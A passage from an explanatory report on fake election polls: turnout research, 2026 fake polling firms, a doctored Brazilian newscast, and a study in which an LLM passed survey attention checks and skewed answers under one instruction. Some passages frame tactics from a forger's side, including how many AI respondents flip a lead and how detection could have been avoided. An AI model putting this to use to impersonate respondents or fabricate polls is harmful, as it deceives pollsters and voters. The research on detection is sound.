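|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.25% | $25 |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 0.21% | $21 |
| 50.5 to 49.5 | 0.0017% | 17 cents |
| 51 to 49 | 5 in a trillion | five millionths of a cent |

In a council election with 3,000 other voters, the chance that one more vote decides the result is about 0.8% if the expected split is 51 to 49, but only about 4 in a billion if it is 55 to 45.

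Real voters cannot be deciding whether to vote only by their chance of casting the deciding vote, because hardly anyone would then vote in an ordinary election. That chance becomes negligible at leads far too small for a typical poll, with its three-point margin of error, to detect. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that about one in 100,000 votes in US congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by exactly one vote.

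One way to fix the model is to drop the assumption that voters know *q*. Suppose a voter thinks that the first candidate will get between 46% and 56% of the vote, with every figure in that range equally likely. With 100,000 other voters, the range contains about 10,000 possible totals, and one of them is a tie, so *p* is about 1 in 10,000. Voting is then worth a dollar, enough to matter to someone who lives next to the polling station. If a convincing poll moved the whole range above 52%, voting would be worth almost nothing.

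Voters may also overestimate *p*. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) suggest in *Projecting Confidence* that they do, because people tend to give too much weight to rare but vivid events. Alternatively, the expected result may affect *D*. Some people enjoy voting for a winner, and others vote partly so that they can tell their friends they did. This possibility matters most to a forger because it can reverse the prediction. If people vote in the hope of deciding the result, a large lead should lower turnout on both sides, but if they enjoy backing a winner, it should raise turnout among the leader's supporters.

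### How much the expected margin changes turnout

The largest measured effect comes from French citizens who knew the result before they voted. Until 2005, France's overseas territories in the Americas and French Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but their polling stations were still open when television channels announced the winner at 8 p.m. Paris time, which was 9 a.m. in French Polynesia. The announcements were nearly always within about a point of the final result, and voters in these territories made up only about 1.5% of the electorate. A reform then moved their vote to Saturday.

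Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these western territories with the eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted first. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. They estimate that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 points, and other versions of their analysis gave between 6 and 18. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where the mainland's results do not decide who represents a territory. This fits their explanation, but with so few territories the parliamentary estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

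A false poll is unlikely to have this large an effect, because the French voters had near-certain information about a finished contest, while someone who reads a poll a week before an election can still doubt it. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* studied a less extreme case and found that turnout in the second round fell by 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before the polling stations closed.

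Ordinary polls seem to matter even less. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, studied 52 national referendum days using records from Geneva, where about 90% of voters post their ballots and officials count the envelopes that arrive each day. A national poll usually came out 11 days before the vote. Until then, turnout was the same however close a race the poll would show. For every 7.65 points by which the poll was closer, roughly the difference between a 62–38 result and a 54–46 one, turnout was about 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days, or about 1.2 points in total.

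Political advertising did not increase until three days after close polls, when most of the extra ballots had already arrived. This makes it hard to attribute the rise in turnout to the campaigns. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that turnout responded more to close polls in cantons whose newspapers reported on them more.

Their evidence from before 1998, when national polls began, helps show who might be vulnerable to a fake poll. Without polls, people presumably guessed the national mood from their neighbours. When a referendum was closer by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), turnout rose by 1.7 points in towns whose past results had tended to be close when the national result was close, but by only 0.7 points in less representative towns. Once polls existed, the figures were 2.5 and 2.7 respectively, so polls made the most difference where neighbours had been a poor guide.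 A false national poll should likewise have more influence on people who can learn little about the rest of the country from their surroundings.

Experiments that give information to individual voters have produced much weaker results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed American voters polls indicating that a race was either close or not close. The voters overestimated the chance of a very close result. They revised their beliefs after seeing the polls, but their turnout did not depend on how close they thought the race was. A much larger follow-up during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship. However, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) did find an effect in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They criticise some earlier experiments for comparing a message about closeness with a message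 about something else, which confuses the effect of the belief with the effect of the wording.

The American and Swiss results are easier to reconcile if the effect of polls on beliefs is separated from the effect of beliefs on turnout. Voters in an experiment keep hearing about the race from other sources, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the two groups' beliefs may no longer have differed by election day. Suppose that thinking a race is one-sided lowers turnout by 5 percentage points, but only one recipient in ten still thinks so on election day. Average turnout would then fall by half a point, and researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their evidence depends on how much their polls changed beliefs. How the polls are delivered also matters. According to Westwood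 and colleagues, phone calls about polls showing a closer race raised turnout among the people reached in an earlier experiment, while experiments with postcards, which may have gone unread, found no effect.

A public poll also reaches whole communities, so people talk about it, and campaigns and newspapers react. An invented poll that spreads widely could set off the same reactions. A fake poll sent privately to scattered voters is more like the postcards, and the effect of a single one would probably also fade as voters saw genuine polls.

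### Which side stays at home

Total turnout can also stay the same while the result changes. Agranov and colleagues showed how this could happen in a laboratory experiment, in which 198 participants, in groups of nine, held 440 elections between red and blue. Before each election, a computer chose one of two jars. One held two red balls and one blue ball, and the other held two blue balls and one red ball. Each participant drew a ball from the chosen jar and received $2 if the ball's colour won. Voting cost either 25 or 50 cents, and participants could abstain.

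In some sessions the researchers revealed which jar the group was drawing from, which was equivalent to a perfect poll. Participants then knew whether they were probably in the majority. Those in the majority voted at a higher rate than those in the minority. The standard model predicts the reverse, because members of a large majority can rely on each other to vote.

| What participants knew | Predicted turnout, 25-cent cost | Actual turnout | Predicted turnout, 50-cent cost | Actual turnout |
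|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the jar | 61% | 55% | 21% | 43% |
| Probably in the majority | 70% | 63% | 19% | 52% |
| Probably in the minority | 100% | 38% | 39% | 27% |

Since about two-thirds of participants were in the majority, average turnout with a 25-cent cost was about 55% whether or not they knew the jar. But knowing it raised the majority's expected share of the votes from about 67% to 77%. A researcher who looked only at total turnout would conclude that the information had no effect. Agranov and colleagues raise this objection to the experiments by Gerber and colleagues, which did not account for which candidate each voter preferred.

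Participants also predicted the results fairly accurately before voting, so mistaken beliefs do not explain the pattern. The more confident people were that their colour would win, the more likely they were to vote, even when they expected a landslide. Agranov and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including risk aversion and regret, and found that a model in which people enjoy voting for the winner explains much of the data. However, the experiment had nine voters and a few cents at stake, and it left out party loyalty, civic duty and get-out-the-vote campaigns.

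The French results point in the same direction, but less reliably. The leader on the mainland tended to do better in the western territories when voters there already knew the result. Morton and colleagues cannot tell whether voters switched to the winner or the loser's supporters stayed at home, and the comparison after the reform covers only four rounds of voting.

In Switzerland, close polls before referendums seem to have helped the trailing side. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated each town's support for that side from the last parliamentary election. After a poll of average closeness, turnout was about 0.24 points higher in towns where this support was 20 points higher. When the poll was one standard deviation closer, the turnout difference was about 0.5 points, and the trailing side's vote share in these towns was about 1.3 points higher than it would have been after an average poll.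 In their simulations, three referendums, including two on immigration, would have gone the other way if all the polls had been of average closeness. Four others would have done so if the polls had been one standard deviation closer.

These simulations probably exaggerate the effect of turnout. At the Swiss average turnout of a little over 40%, an extra quarter of a point could raise the trailing side's share by only about 0.3 points, even if every additional voter supported it. The remaining point must come from something else, such as voters who switched sides or supporters of the leading side who stayed at home. People may also follow their party more faithfully in referendums that are close anyway. The daily counts in Geneva avoid this problem because they compare turnout before and after the same poll, but they do not show how anyone voted.

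In both the Swiss and laboratory findings, supporters of the losing side were less likely to vote when the gap seemed large. The findings differ mainly in how the leader's supporters behaved.

### Forecasts that make a lead look safe

Westwood and colleagues suspect that confidence in victory keeps the leader's supporters at home. They studied forecasts of the probability that a candidate will win, which became prominent in the United States with websites such as FiveThirtyEight. Such a forecast makes a small lead look decisive. If a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote with a typical error of 2 points, the probability of winning is about 84%. With a typical error of 1 point, it is about 98%.

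In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, people who saw the leading candidate's probability of winning were more certain that the candidate would win than people who saw the equivalent vote share. Roughly one in ten confused the two, and someone who reads an 84% chance of winning as 84% of the vote will expect a landslide. In a second experiment, a game that simulated elections, participants voted less as the published probability moved away from 50%, while vote share forecasts had no detectable effect.

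The evidence from real elections is weaker. In 2016, when forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chances at between 70% and 99%, according to Good Authority, more than 30% of Democrats in a long-running academic survey expected her to win comfortably. Since 1952, respondents to that survey who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" have been about 2.5% less likely to vote. Westwood and colleagues adjusted for the actual margin and for whether people had voted before, but people who expect an easy win may still differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow politics. A 2020 study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite found that supporters of the leading side tend to turn out more.

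Forecasts appeal to forgers because they can mislead without any invented interviews. Westwood and colleagues cite evidence that the real error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. A forecaster who ignores the difference can take genuine polls showing 52% and report a 98% chance of victory instead of 84%, and a reader would need to know some statistics to notice.

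### The direction of a fake lead

A false forecast that candidate A will beat candidate B in a landslide may help A by discouraging B's supporters from voting. But it may also hurt A by making A's supporters complacent or by alarming B's supporters into voting in larger numbers.

In the earlier example of two candidates with 50,000 supporters each, small differences in these reactions can change which candidate benefits. Suppose 5,000 people on each side believe the fake. If turnout falls by 2 points among A's believers and 3 points among B's, A loses 100 votes and B loses 150, a net gain of 50 for A. If the two figures are reversed, A has a net loss of 50. If turnout falls by 2 points among A's believers but rises by 1 point among B's because they are alarmed, A has a net loss of 150. No study measures these percentages precisely enough for a forger to know which case applies. Each abstention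 also changes the margin by only one vote, half as much as a switched vote.

Choosing the size of a false lead for A is also difficult. The Swiss results suggest that a narrow deficit motivates the trailing side, so a modest fake lead could bring out B's supporters. A huge lead should discourage them more, but it is also harder to believe and more likely to make A's supporters complacent. In the laboratory, when participants took a poll among themselves before voting, small leads tended to grow in the vote and landslide leads tended to shrink.

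A forger working for B might therefore do better to publish a poll that shows B slightly behind. The Swiss evidence supports this, but the laboratory evidence suggests that expected losers vote less than expected winners, and Bursztyn and colleagues cite a field experiment in South Africa that also favours the expected winner. The forger could avoid the choice by sending B's opponents a poll that shows they have no chance and B's supporters an encouraging one, as long as neither poll reached the other side.

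Someone who stays at home because of a false landslide can still vote if a correction arrives before the polls close, but someone who has posted a ballot because of a false tie cannot take it back. In Geneva, the clearest response to a close poll came within three days, so a correction a week later would have been too late for those ballots.

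## Invented polls and invented polling firms

Few people believe a percentage that has no source, so whoever invents a poll also has to supply someone who appears to have carried it out. In the United States in 2026, forgers twice invented a polling firm, and a real firm altered the answers of people it had interviewed. In Brazil in 2022, forgers used a television newsreader instead.

### Median Strategies

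In early August 2026, a previously unknown organisation called Median Strategies began publishing election polls. In its first social media post, it said polling had "a credibility problem" and promised to fix it by taking no campaign or party money. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old who had recently finished college, told the Guardian that he ran Median alone and built its website with AI, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*.

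Prakash made up results for three contests. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, he put Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist state legislator, 23 points ahead of David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive. In Nevada, he gave the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, a five-point lead in his re-election race. In Los Angeles, he put Mayor Karen Bass on 50% and her challenger, city councillor Nithya Raman, on 39%. The Los Angeles figures appear in the Washington Examiner's *Karen Bass touted fake poll that showed big lead*.

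According to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*, the Los Angeles release attributed Bass's lead to people who had voted in the June primary for Spencer Pratt, a Republican reality television star. This was plausible because Pratt's voters now had to choose between two Democrats, and Raman was the more left-wing. The size of the lead was still surprising, as Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026) notes, because Bass had a low approval rating and had recently suffered setbacks on homelessness.

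Crowley beat Hong in Wisconsin on 11 August by about 4,000 votes, 39.8% to 39.3%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report* (2026). Median's error of more than 23 points did not expose it, probably because genuine pollsters had also put Hong far ahead.

Median's Los Angeles poll led to its exposure. Bass promoted the poll on X that same week as a sign of momentum, and the California Post and several local television and radio stations covered it. After a Los Angeles Times reporter began asking questions, Median told the newspaper on Monday 17 August that the results were fake, and replaced its website with a notice withdrawing every poll. It called the project a "short-term social experiment" to see how polling figures spread when nobody checks them. It declined interviews and would not say who was behind the project, according to TheWrap's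 *Mayor Bass Falls for Fake Poll Showing Double-Digit Lead Over Nithya Raman*.

The anonymity lasted three days, until the Guardian traced domain registration details and other web records to a profile in Prakash's name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He admitted everything and apologised to the campaigns of Bass, Raman and Hong. By then, Bass's campaign had deleted its post. It defended itself by saying that multiple news outlets had reported the poll, and called for the prosecution of any "bad faith attempts to influence elections".

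It is unclear whether the polls were really an "experiment". Prakash withdrew them only after the reporter's questions, so nobody knows how long he would otherwise have left them up. FiftyPlusOne, a polling analysis site that veterans of FiveThirtyEight launched in 2025, suggested that the experiment might have been just an excuse, since Median had been unable to give several organisations the details of its methods they had asked for. The forecaster Nate Silver guessed that the people behind the polls were scammers. The only evidence about a financial motive favours Prakash. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of his trades, who said that Kalshi, one of the two big prediction markets, had reviewed his account and found no bets on the races whose polls he had faked. An employee of the other, Polymarket,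 said he did not appear to have an account there, but this check is weaker because Polymarket's overseas platform lets people trade anonymously.

### What AI contributed

Inventing poll figures does not require AI. In August 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, a man set up a Twitter account called Carleton Polling to test whether Republicans would share polls from a dubious source if they liked the results. Doug Mastriano, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, did so, as did the news site Breitbart, according to the liberal blog Crooks and Liars' *Fake Pollster Doug Mastriano Retweeted* (2022). More than a decade earlier, the firm Research 2000 supplied a political website with polls that the site later called fraudulent.

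AI makes it easier to fake the material that accompanies a poll's headline number. According to a summary of a podcast from Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter by the pollster G. Elliott Morris, "enterprising young coders" can now easily fabricate a poll's paperwork, toplines and crosstabs. Toplines are the overall results, and crosstabs are the breakdowns by age, sex, party and so on. Crosstabs are tedious to fake by hand because they have to match the toplines. If women make up 52% of a sample and 53% of them back a candidate, while the overall figure is 50%, then about 47% of men must back that candidate. The breakdowns by age, region and party must also average out to 50%. A short program can satisfy all these conditions, and a language model can write both the program and the commentary on the results.

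Prakash seems to have needed little of this. NOTUS reports that the Los Angeles poll was three pages long and had a one-sentence methodology section, but the Washington Examiner wrote that Median's polls had "all the trappings" of legitimate ones. Both descriptions may be fair, because a reader who sees a tidy website with a methodology section may not stop to read the section. Prakash concluded that a fake poll spreads easily "if you just make it look a bit pretty". In his case, AI did the work of a web designer, which a determined person could have done with a template and a little more time.

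### How far the Median polls travelled

The New York Times, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne, major aggregators that collect and average polls, all left Median out, according to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). The Times and FiftyPlusOne had noticed that basic information was missing, such as who ran the firm, and wrote to Median to ask about it but got no answer.

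The polls spread through people who did not check them, including social media accounts that repost polls. A popular account on X shared the Nevada figures. Traugott (2026) notes in *Reading the 2026 Polls* that large national newspapers often have their own polling expert, while local outlets don't. Local newsrooms that saw the Los Angeles poll also saw the mayor promoting it, which must have looked like a kind of endorsement. The mayor's campaign later pointed to the newsrooms as a similar endorsement.

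Prices and trades on two prediction markets are a rough measure of how seriously people took the figures. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no visible movement on either market. Peoples and colleagues found that after the Los Angeles poll, the Kalshi price of a contract on a Bass win rose from about 63 cents to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. Trading had been thin that week, with a typical trade under $10.

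A Kalshi spokesman said that the markets "barely reacted at all", which is right as far as the price goes. By Bayes' rule, a move from 63% to 65% means that traders treated the poll as only about 1.09 times as likely to appear if Bass was going to win as if she was going to lose. A trusted poll showing a 12-point lead should have moved the price much more. Even the small move may have had other causes, since a few trades can shift the price in a market this thin. It also left little room for profit. Someone who bought 5,000 contracts at 63 cents and sold them all at 65 would have made $100 before fees. Still, the burst of buying suggests that some people were watching for such news and acted before checking it.

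Accounts differ on whether the Wisconsin poll had any effect. The Washington Examiner says the poll went viral and fed the false perception that Hong would be the nominee. Axios more cautiously says it reinforced an existing consensus. Peoples and colleagues report that the Wisconsin posts drew little reaction. The conservative site The Daily Wire points out in *Mysterious group admits to faking polls* that many other polls also had Hong more than 20 points ahead, including one from Marquette University Law School, a real pollster.

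The more cautious accounts are easier to believe. By Simon's formula, the fake poll should have had little effect, because its lead was close to the one in genuine polls. Suppose it added three points to a genuine lead of 20, or about 1.5 points to Hong's share. If *b* is 0.05, she would have gained less than a tenth of a point, or about 600 votes out of roughly 800,000. The poll could also have lost her votes, if the prospect of an easy win kept some of her supporters at home. The margin of four thousand votes was small enough that many minor influences could have decided the primary, but the genuine polls were a much larger source of false confidence than Prakash was.

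A fake that agrees with the real polls is therefore hard to spot but not very useful. The Los Angeles poll contradicted what people believed about Bass's popularity, which made it newsworthy but also gave a reporter a reason to look into it.

### Wedgewood Polls

When Median's fraud came out, Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, admitted to Peoples and colleagues that her checks could fail because a fake firm might invent believable answers to her questions. A second fake firm, Wedgewood Polls, had already done so.

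Wedgewood appeared in June 2026 and published polls for about four months. *The Polling Pretenders* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that its polls entered the New York Times database and the averages of aggregators used by CBS News, NewsNation and The Hill. When FiftyPlusOne asked about the firm's background, Wedgewood named its leaders and described its start-up capital and future plans. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Wedgewood answered all of the Times's questions about how it drew its samples, contacted people, weighted the results and paid for the work. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling. Wedgewood also raised money online for a poll of Nebraska, and the head of data science at another aggregator donated because he wanted to support young pollsters.

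Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe how they exposed the fraud. In October, a source they trusted gave them evidence that Wedgewood might be inventing its data. They asked for the raw data from its latest poll, meaning the file with one row for each person interviewed. The poll, of Mississippi's Senate race, had the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, only four points ahead of the Democrat, Scott Colom. Wedgewood had released it a few hours after a well-known forecaster unexpectedly rated the race as slightly more competitive.

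The file Wedgewood sent was suspiciously clean. Pollsters who recruit people online usually get too many of some groups and too few of others. They correct this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others', but heavier weighting makes a poll less precise. The design effect measures this loss. In a large academic survey of the 2024 election it was 2.4, so 600 interviews would be only about as precise as 250 from a perfectly balanced sample. In Wedgewood's file it was 1.18, which would make 600 interviews about as precise as 508.

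A low design effect is odd but proves nothing, so the investigators looked for something Wedgewood could not have known. Wedgewood claimed to have used Pollfish, a company that recruits people through mobile apps and games. FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews about the same race, only to see the identification numbers. Pollfish gives every respondent a number, and about half of these start with a hyphen. It also numbers all its interviews in one sequence, so later interviews have higher numbers. Pollfish confirmed that its system should work this way, and another pollster's file followed the same pattern, but Wedgewood's did not.

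FiftyPlusOne sent Wedgewood its findings on 20 October and asked for comment. Wedgewood responded publicly that it had fabricated nearly all its polls as part of an "experimental project" to find out how easily a fake firm could gain a following. "Far too easy," it concluded. It maintained that the Nebraska poll was genuine. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* (2026) suggests that this may be because taking donations for a fake poll would be a crime. It also suggests that the real motive was political, financial or both, but calls all such theories tentative. *What we know about who's behind the fake polling operation Wedgewood Polls* (Cathell, 2026) gives more than one answer to who ran Wedgewood. The identification numbers don't show how Wedgewood made its file. It could have used AI, used a spreadsheet or edited someone else's data.

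Wedgewood may have done more harm than Median. *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Wedgewood's June poll put Mallory McMorrow, a state senator seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate in Michigan, in single digits. McMorrow says that her fundraising then "dried up" and that reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit. She suspended her campaign on 5 July, a month before the primary (Associated Press, *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign*, 2026). But *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data* (Raw Story, 2026) notes that several firms had her trailing by a wide margin during the race, so she might have faced the same pressure without Wedgewood's false poll.

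Mississippi was more exposed than Michigan in one respect. Wedgewood's fake poll appeared to be the only poll of the Senate race there since August, according to Talking Points Memo. Unlike the earlier example of one invented poll among nine honest ones, there were apparently no recent honest polls to offset it, so anyone who wanted to know how the race stood in mid-October had little else to go on.

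### The Public Sentiment Institute

A firm can also conduct a real survey and then change the answers. The Public Sentiment Institute did this in its polling of Florida's 2026 Republican primary for governor, and the change benefited a candidate whose campaign had paid the firm.

FiftyPlusOne found in public campaign spending records that James Fishback's campaign paid the institute $1,575 on 9 June for "Polling/survey". The institute released polls of the primary on 10 June and 30 June without mentioning a sponsor. On 13 August it released another, with a statement that no candidate or campaign had "sponsored, commissioned or paid for this research". FiftyPlusOne asked whether any of these were campaign polls and got no answer.

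The institute then explained why its polls had overstated Fishback's support so badly. It said it had expected too many young people to vote, which is an ordinary mistake, and had also reassigned respondents. Its data showed Jay Collins, the state's lieutenant governor, with more than 20%, which the institute thought was too high. It blamed its text-message panel, picked out Collins supporters who otherwise seemed to resemble a rival's voters, and "leaned those respondents toward James Fishback". Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%, so the institute's original figure for Collins had been about right.

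The method is powerful because each change lowers one candidate's share and raises the other's. In a poll of 1,000 people, moving 50 from one candidate to another changes the gap between them by ten points. The sample size and dates are still true, and the pollster can describe its methods without inventing anything, as long as it leaves out that step.

The institute called the decision an error "and it was ours alone", and there is no evidence that Fishback's campaign asked for it. But a firm that had taken a candidate's money should have been especially wary of a correction that favoured him. FiftyPlusOne banned the institute permanently and removed its polls. It also suspended another firm, Patriot Polling, whose chief executive had received $1,500 from the Fishback campaign twelve days before the firm released a poll of the primary with no sponsor listed. In that case FiftyPlusOne found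 undisclosed payment but no altered answers, and Patriot Polling did not respond to its questions.

The Public Sentiment Institute did not need AI for any of this. Its fraud came to light in the same week as Median's, and people tended to lump the two together. Asking whether anyone had been interviewed would have exposed only Median's.

### False polls from trusted newsreaders

During Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, an altered clip of *Jornal Nacional*, the main evening news programme on the Globo television network, circulated online. In it, the presenter Renata Vasconcellos appeared to announce a poll in which President Jair Bolsonaro led his challenger, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The real bulletin had reported that Lula was ahead. Lula won the runoff by 50.9% to 49.1%, but the result does not show whether the clip gained Bolsonaro any votes.

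A televised poll report is unusually easy to doctor. The presenter has already spoken both candidates' names and percentages, so a forger can reverse the result with ordinary editing software by rearranging the words and changing the on-screen graphic. The forger needs voice cloning and lip-sync software only to make the presenter say something new, such as a figure that was not in the bulletin or the name of a pollster that does not exist. AI therefore gives the forger a wider choice of false results and makes the edits harder to hear.

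The forger who doctors a newscast also borrows a reputation instead of building one. Prakash had to persuade people that Median existed, and Wedgewood had to keep corresponding with suspicious professionals. A doctored newscast can go straight to viewers on social media or in private chat groups, so its maker doesn't have to satisfy an aggregator or answer a reporter. Those viewers already trust the presenter and know her programme reports polls.

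A faked clip of a broadcast poll is easy to disprove because the broadcaster has the original recording and the pollster has published its own figures. Either can deny the clip within hours, and anyone who watched the programme will remember it differently. But a denial on television may not reach the chat group where the clip is circulating, and viewers who dislike the broadcaster may not believe it.

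### Cost and weak points

The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What it takes | Whom the forger must fool | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures on a website (Median) | One person and an AI-built site | Candidates, reposting accounts, local newsrooms | Silence when someone asks who did the interviews |
| Invented firm with false raw data (Wedgewood) | Months of emails and convincing data files | Aggregators as well | Data that do not match the survey company's own records |
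| Real interviews with altered answers (Public Sentiment Institute) | A genuine survey and a few changes to the file | Aggregators and anyone who trusts the firm | Payment records, the election result, an insider's account |
| Doctored newscast (Brazil) | A recorded bulletin and editing or voice-cloning software | Viewers | The original broadcast and the pollster's published figures |

AI saves the most work when the polling firm is invented. Building a convincing website used to be the expensive part of Median's method, but it no longer is. The hard part of Wedgewood's method was answering experts' questions about sampling and weighting, then producing a matching file of individual survey responses. A language model can help with both, so a novice may soon be able to attempt what seems to have required some knowledge of the industry. Altering a real survey still requires real interviews,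 and AI does little to make those cheaper unless AI programs are also answering the questions.

Disproving an invented poll takes more time and money than making one up. FiftyPlusOne spent $900 and several people's time to disprove a single poll from a firm that had published many. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, condemned the fabrication of data after Median's confession, but Wedgewood kept publishing for two more months.

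The known cases probably make forgers look more careless than they are. Median ignored questions it should have expected, and both fake firms confessed soon after someone confronted them with evidence or a deadline. FiftyPlusOne had received tips about Wedgewood before October, but only the last one came with evidence. If Wedgewood had bought one small survey from Pollfish, it would have seen how the company numbers its interviews and could have copied the pattern.

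## Artificial respondents and simulated polls

FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood because the firm had no genuine interview records to hand over. A poll answered by artificial respondents does have such records, because the pollster writes real questions, pays a survey company and receives a numbered row of data for every completed interview, including any that a program completed. An honest pollster can therefore publish false figures without knowing it.

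### How online panels recruit people

How easily a program could get into a poll depends on how the pollster finds respondents. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Courtney Kennedy, who leads the American research institute's work on survey methods, contrasts two approaches. Pew picks home addresses at random from a list covering the United States and writes to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel takes people who sign up, for example after seeing a social media advert offering a reward for answering surveys. Opt-in polls tend to be much cheaper, because persuading randomly chosen strangers to take part takes time and labour.

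Pollsters correct opt-in samples with weighting and statistical models. Strength In Numbers' *All polls are models now* (2026) places most polls somewhere between a carefully drawn sample and a convenience sample that models have adjusted to roughly match the population. These corrections rely on what respondents say about themselves, so they can compensate for having too few young men in a sample, but not for fake respondents who claim to be young men.

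Most people who cheat on surveys do it for the reward. Kennedy imagines someone who runs five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, and earns $30,000 a month. In Pew's panel, the same person would have one account, take fewer than two surveys a month and earn about $22.

Cheats of this kind don't care who is ahead. A few false answers distort a poll much more when they all favor the same candidate. If 10% of a sample choose between two candidates at random, a real lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.5. If the same 10% all choose the trailing candidate, the real leader appears to trail by 5.5.

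### What Westwood's program passed

Sean Westwood built a program to test how well an AI could pass as a survey-taker, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). He gave it a new persona for each trial, with an age, sex, race, education, income, state and party. The program remembered its earlier answers so that later ones would agree with them. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and more capable models have since been released.

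Survey companies use attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly should get right, to catch bots and careless people. The program answered 20 such questions, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and all 10 were on two of the questions. It never claimed to have been to the moon or to have been elected president. When Westwood asked it to do tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, it declined 97.7% of the time.

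It was less convincing on general knowledge. Asked for state capitals, it got 74.8% right, which Westwood considers unrealistically good for ordinary respondents.

Westwood then added one instruction telling the personas to give answers favourable to one party while still reporting their own partisanship accurately. Without the instruction, 38.3% of the personas preferred the Republican in a 2028 presidential race, compared with 97.3% under a pro-Republican instruction and 1% under a pro-Democratic one. Approval of President Trump was 34% without an instruction, 98.3% with the pro-Republican one and 0% with the pro-Democratic one. The share of personas calling themselves Republicans stayed between 23% and 27% throughout. A pollster who checked the balance of parties in such a sample would therefore see nothing wrong, and weighting by party would not remove the bias.

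The instruction was blunt, and Westwood acknowledges that a sample made up entirely of these respondents would look fraudulent. He warns about mixing a few of them into a large number of real people. Each completed survey cost about five cents.

These results concern the quality of the answers. To save time, Westwood had the model generate most of them directly instead of entering them into live survey pages, though he also demonstrated the full process in the survey software Qualtrics. The study did not test whether the program could join a commercial panel and stay there.

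### How few false answers can reverse a lead

Suppose a poll has *n* real respondents and the leading candidate is ahead by *L*, written as a fraction, so that a one-point lead is 0.01. The leader then has *Ln* more supporters in the sample than the rival. If *k* artificial respondents all choose the rival, the difference falls to *Ln* − *k* and the sample grows to *n* + *k*. Before any weighting, the new lead is

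(*Ln* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*)

False answers for the trailing candidate reverse a poll lead when their number, *k*, is greater than *Ln*, where *L* is the lead as a fraction of the sample and *n* is the sample size. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead equals 15.99 respondents, so 16 false answers reverse it.

| Real lead | Poll of 600 | Poll of 1,000 | Poll of 1,599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 11 | 16 |
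| 2 points | 13 | 21 | 32 |
| 3 points | 19 | 31 | 48 |

As a rule of thumb, every 1% of a poll's respondents who are false and favour the same candidate moves the lead by about one point. Surveying more people doesn't reduce this error if the share of false respondents stays the same.

Westwood did this calculation for seven major national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 artificial respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The formula implies leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points.

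Westwood also estimates that 55 to 97 artificial respondents would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. That is about 45 more than it takes to change the leader, and would give the new leader a lead of about 2.7 points. This lead exceeds the margin of error on one candidate's share, about 2.5 points in a poll of this size, but not the larger margin on the gap between the candidates. Exceeding that larger margin would take roughly 90 to 140 artificial respondents.

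Averaging several polls offers only limited protection. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people in a close race, with an attacker who got into only five of them. Fewer than 30 false answers in each of the five turned a narrow lead in the average into a statistical tie. For example, if the leader is really one point ahead and 30 false answers for the other candidate go into a poll of 1,500, the lead becomes (15 − 30) / 1,530, or about −1 point. Five polls at +1 and five at −1 average to zero. A two-point change is well within the usual variation between polls, so none of the five would stand out.

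Westwood concludes that even someone with few resources could create "a false sense of public momentum". The polls would change expectations in this way if voters respond to small rises as they did in Barnfield's experiments. The effect on votes should be much smaller. Moving the lead two points toward a candidate adds only one point to their published share, which would gain them 0.05 points of real support if *b* in Simon's formula is 0.05.

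### Whether artificial respondents have reached the panels

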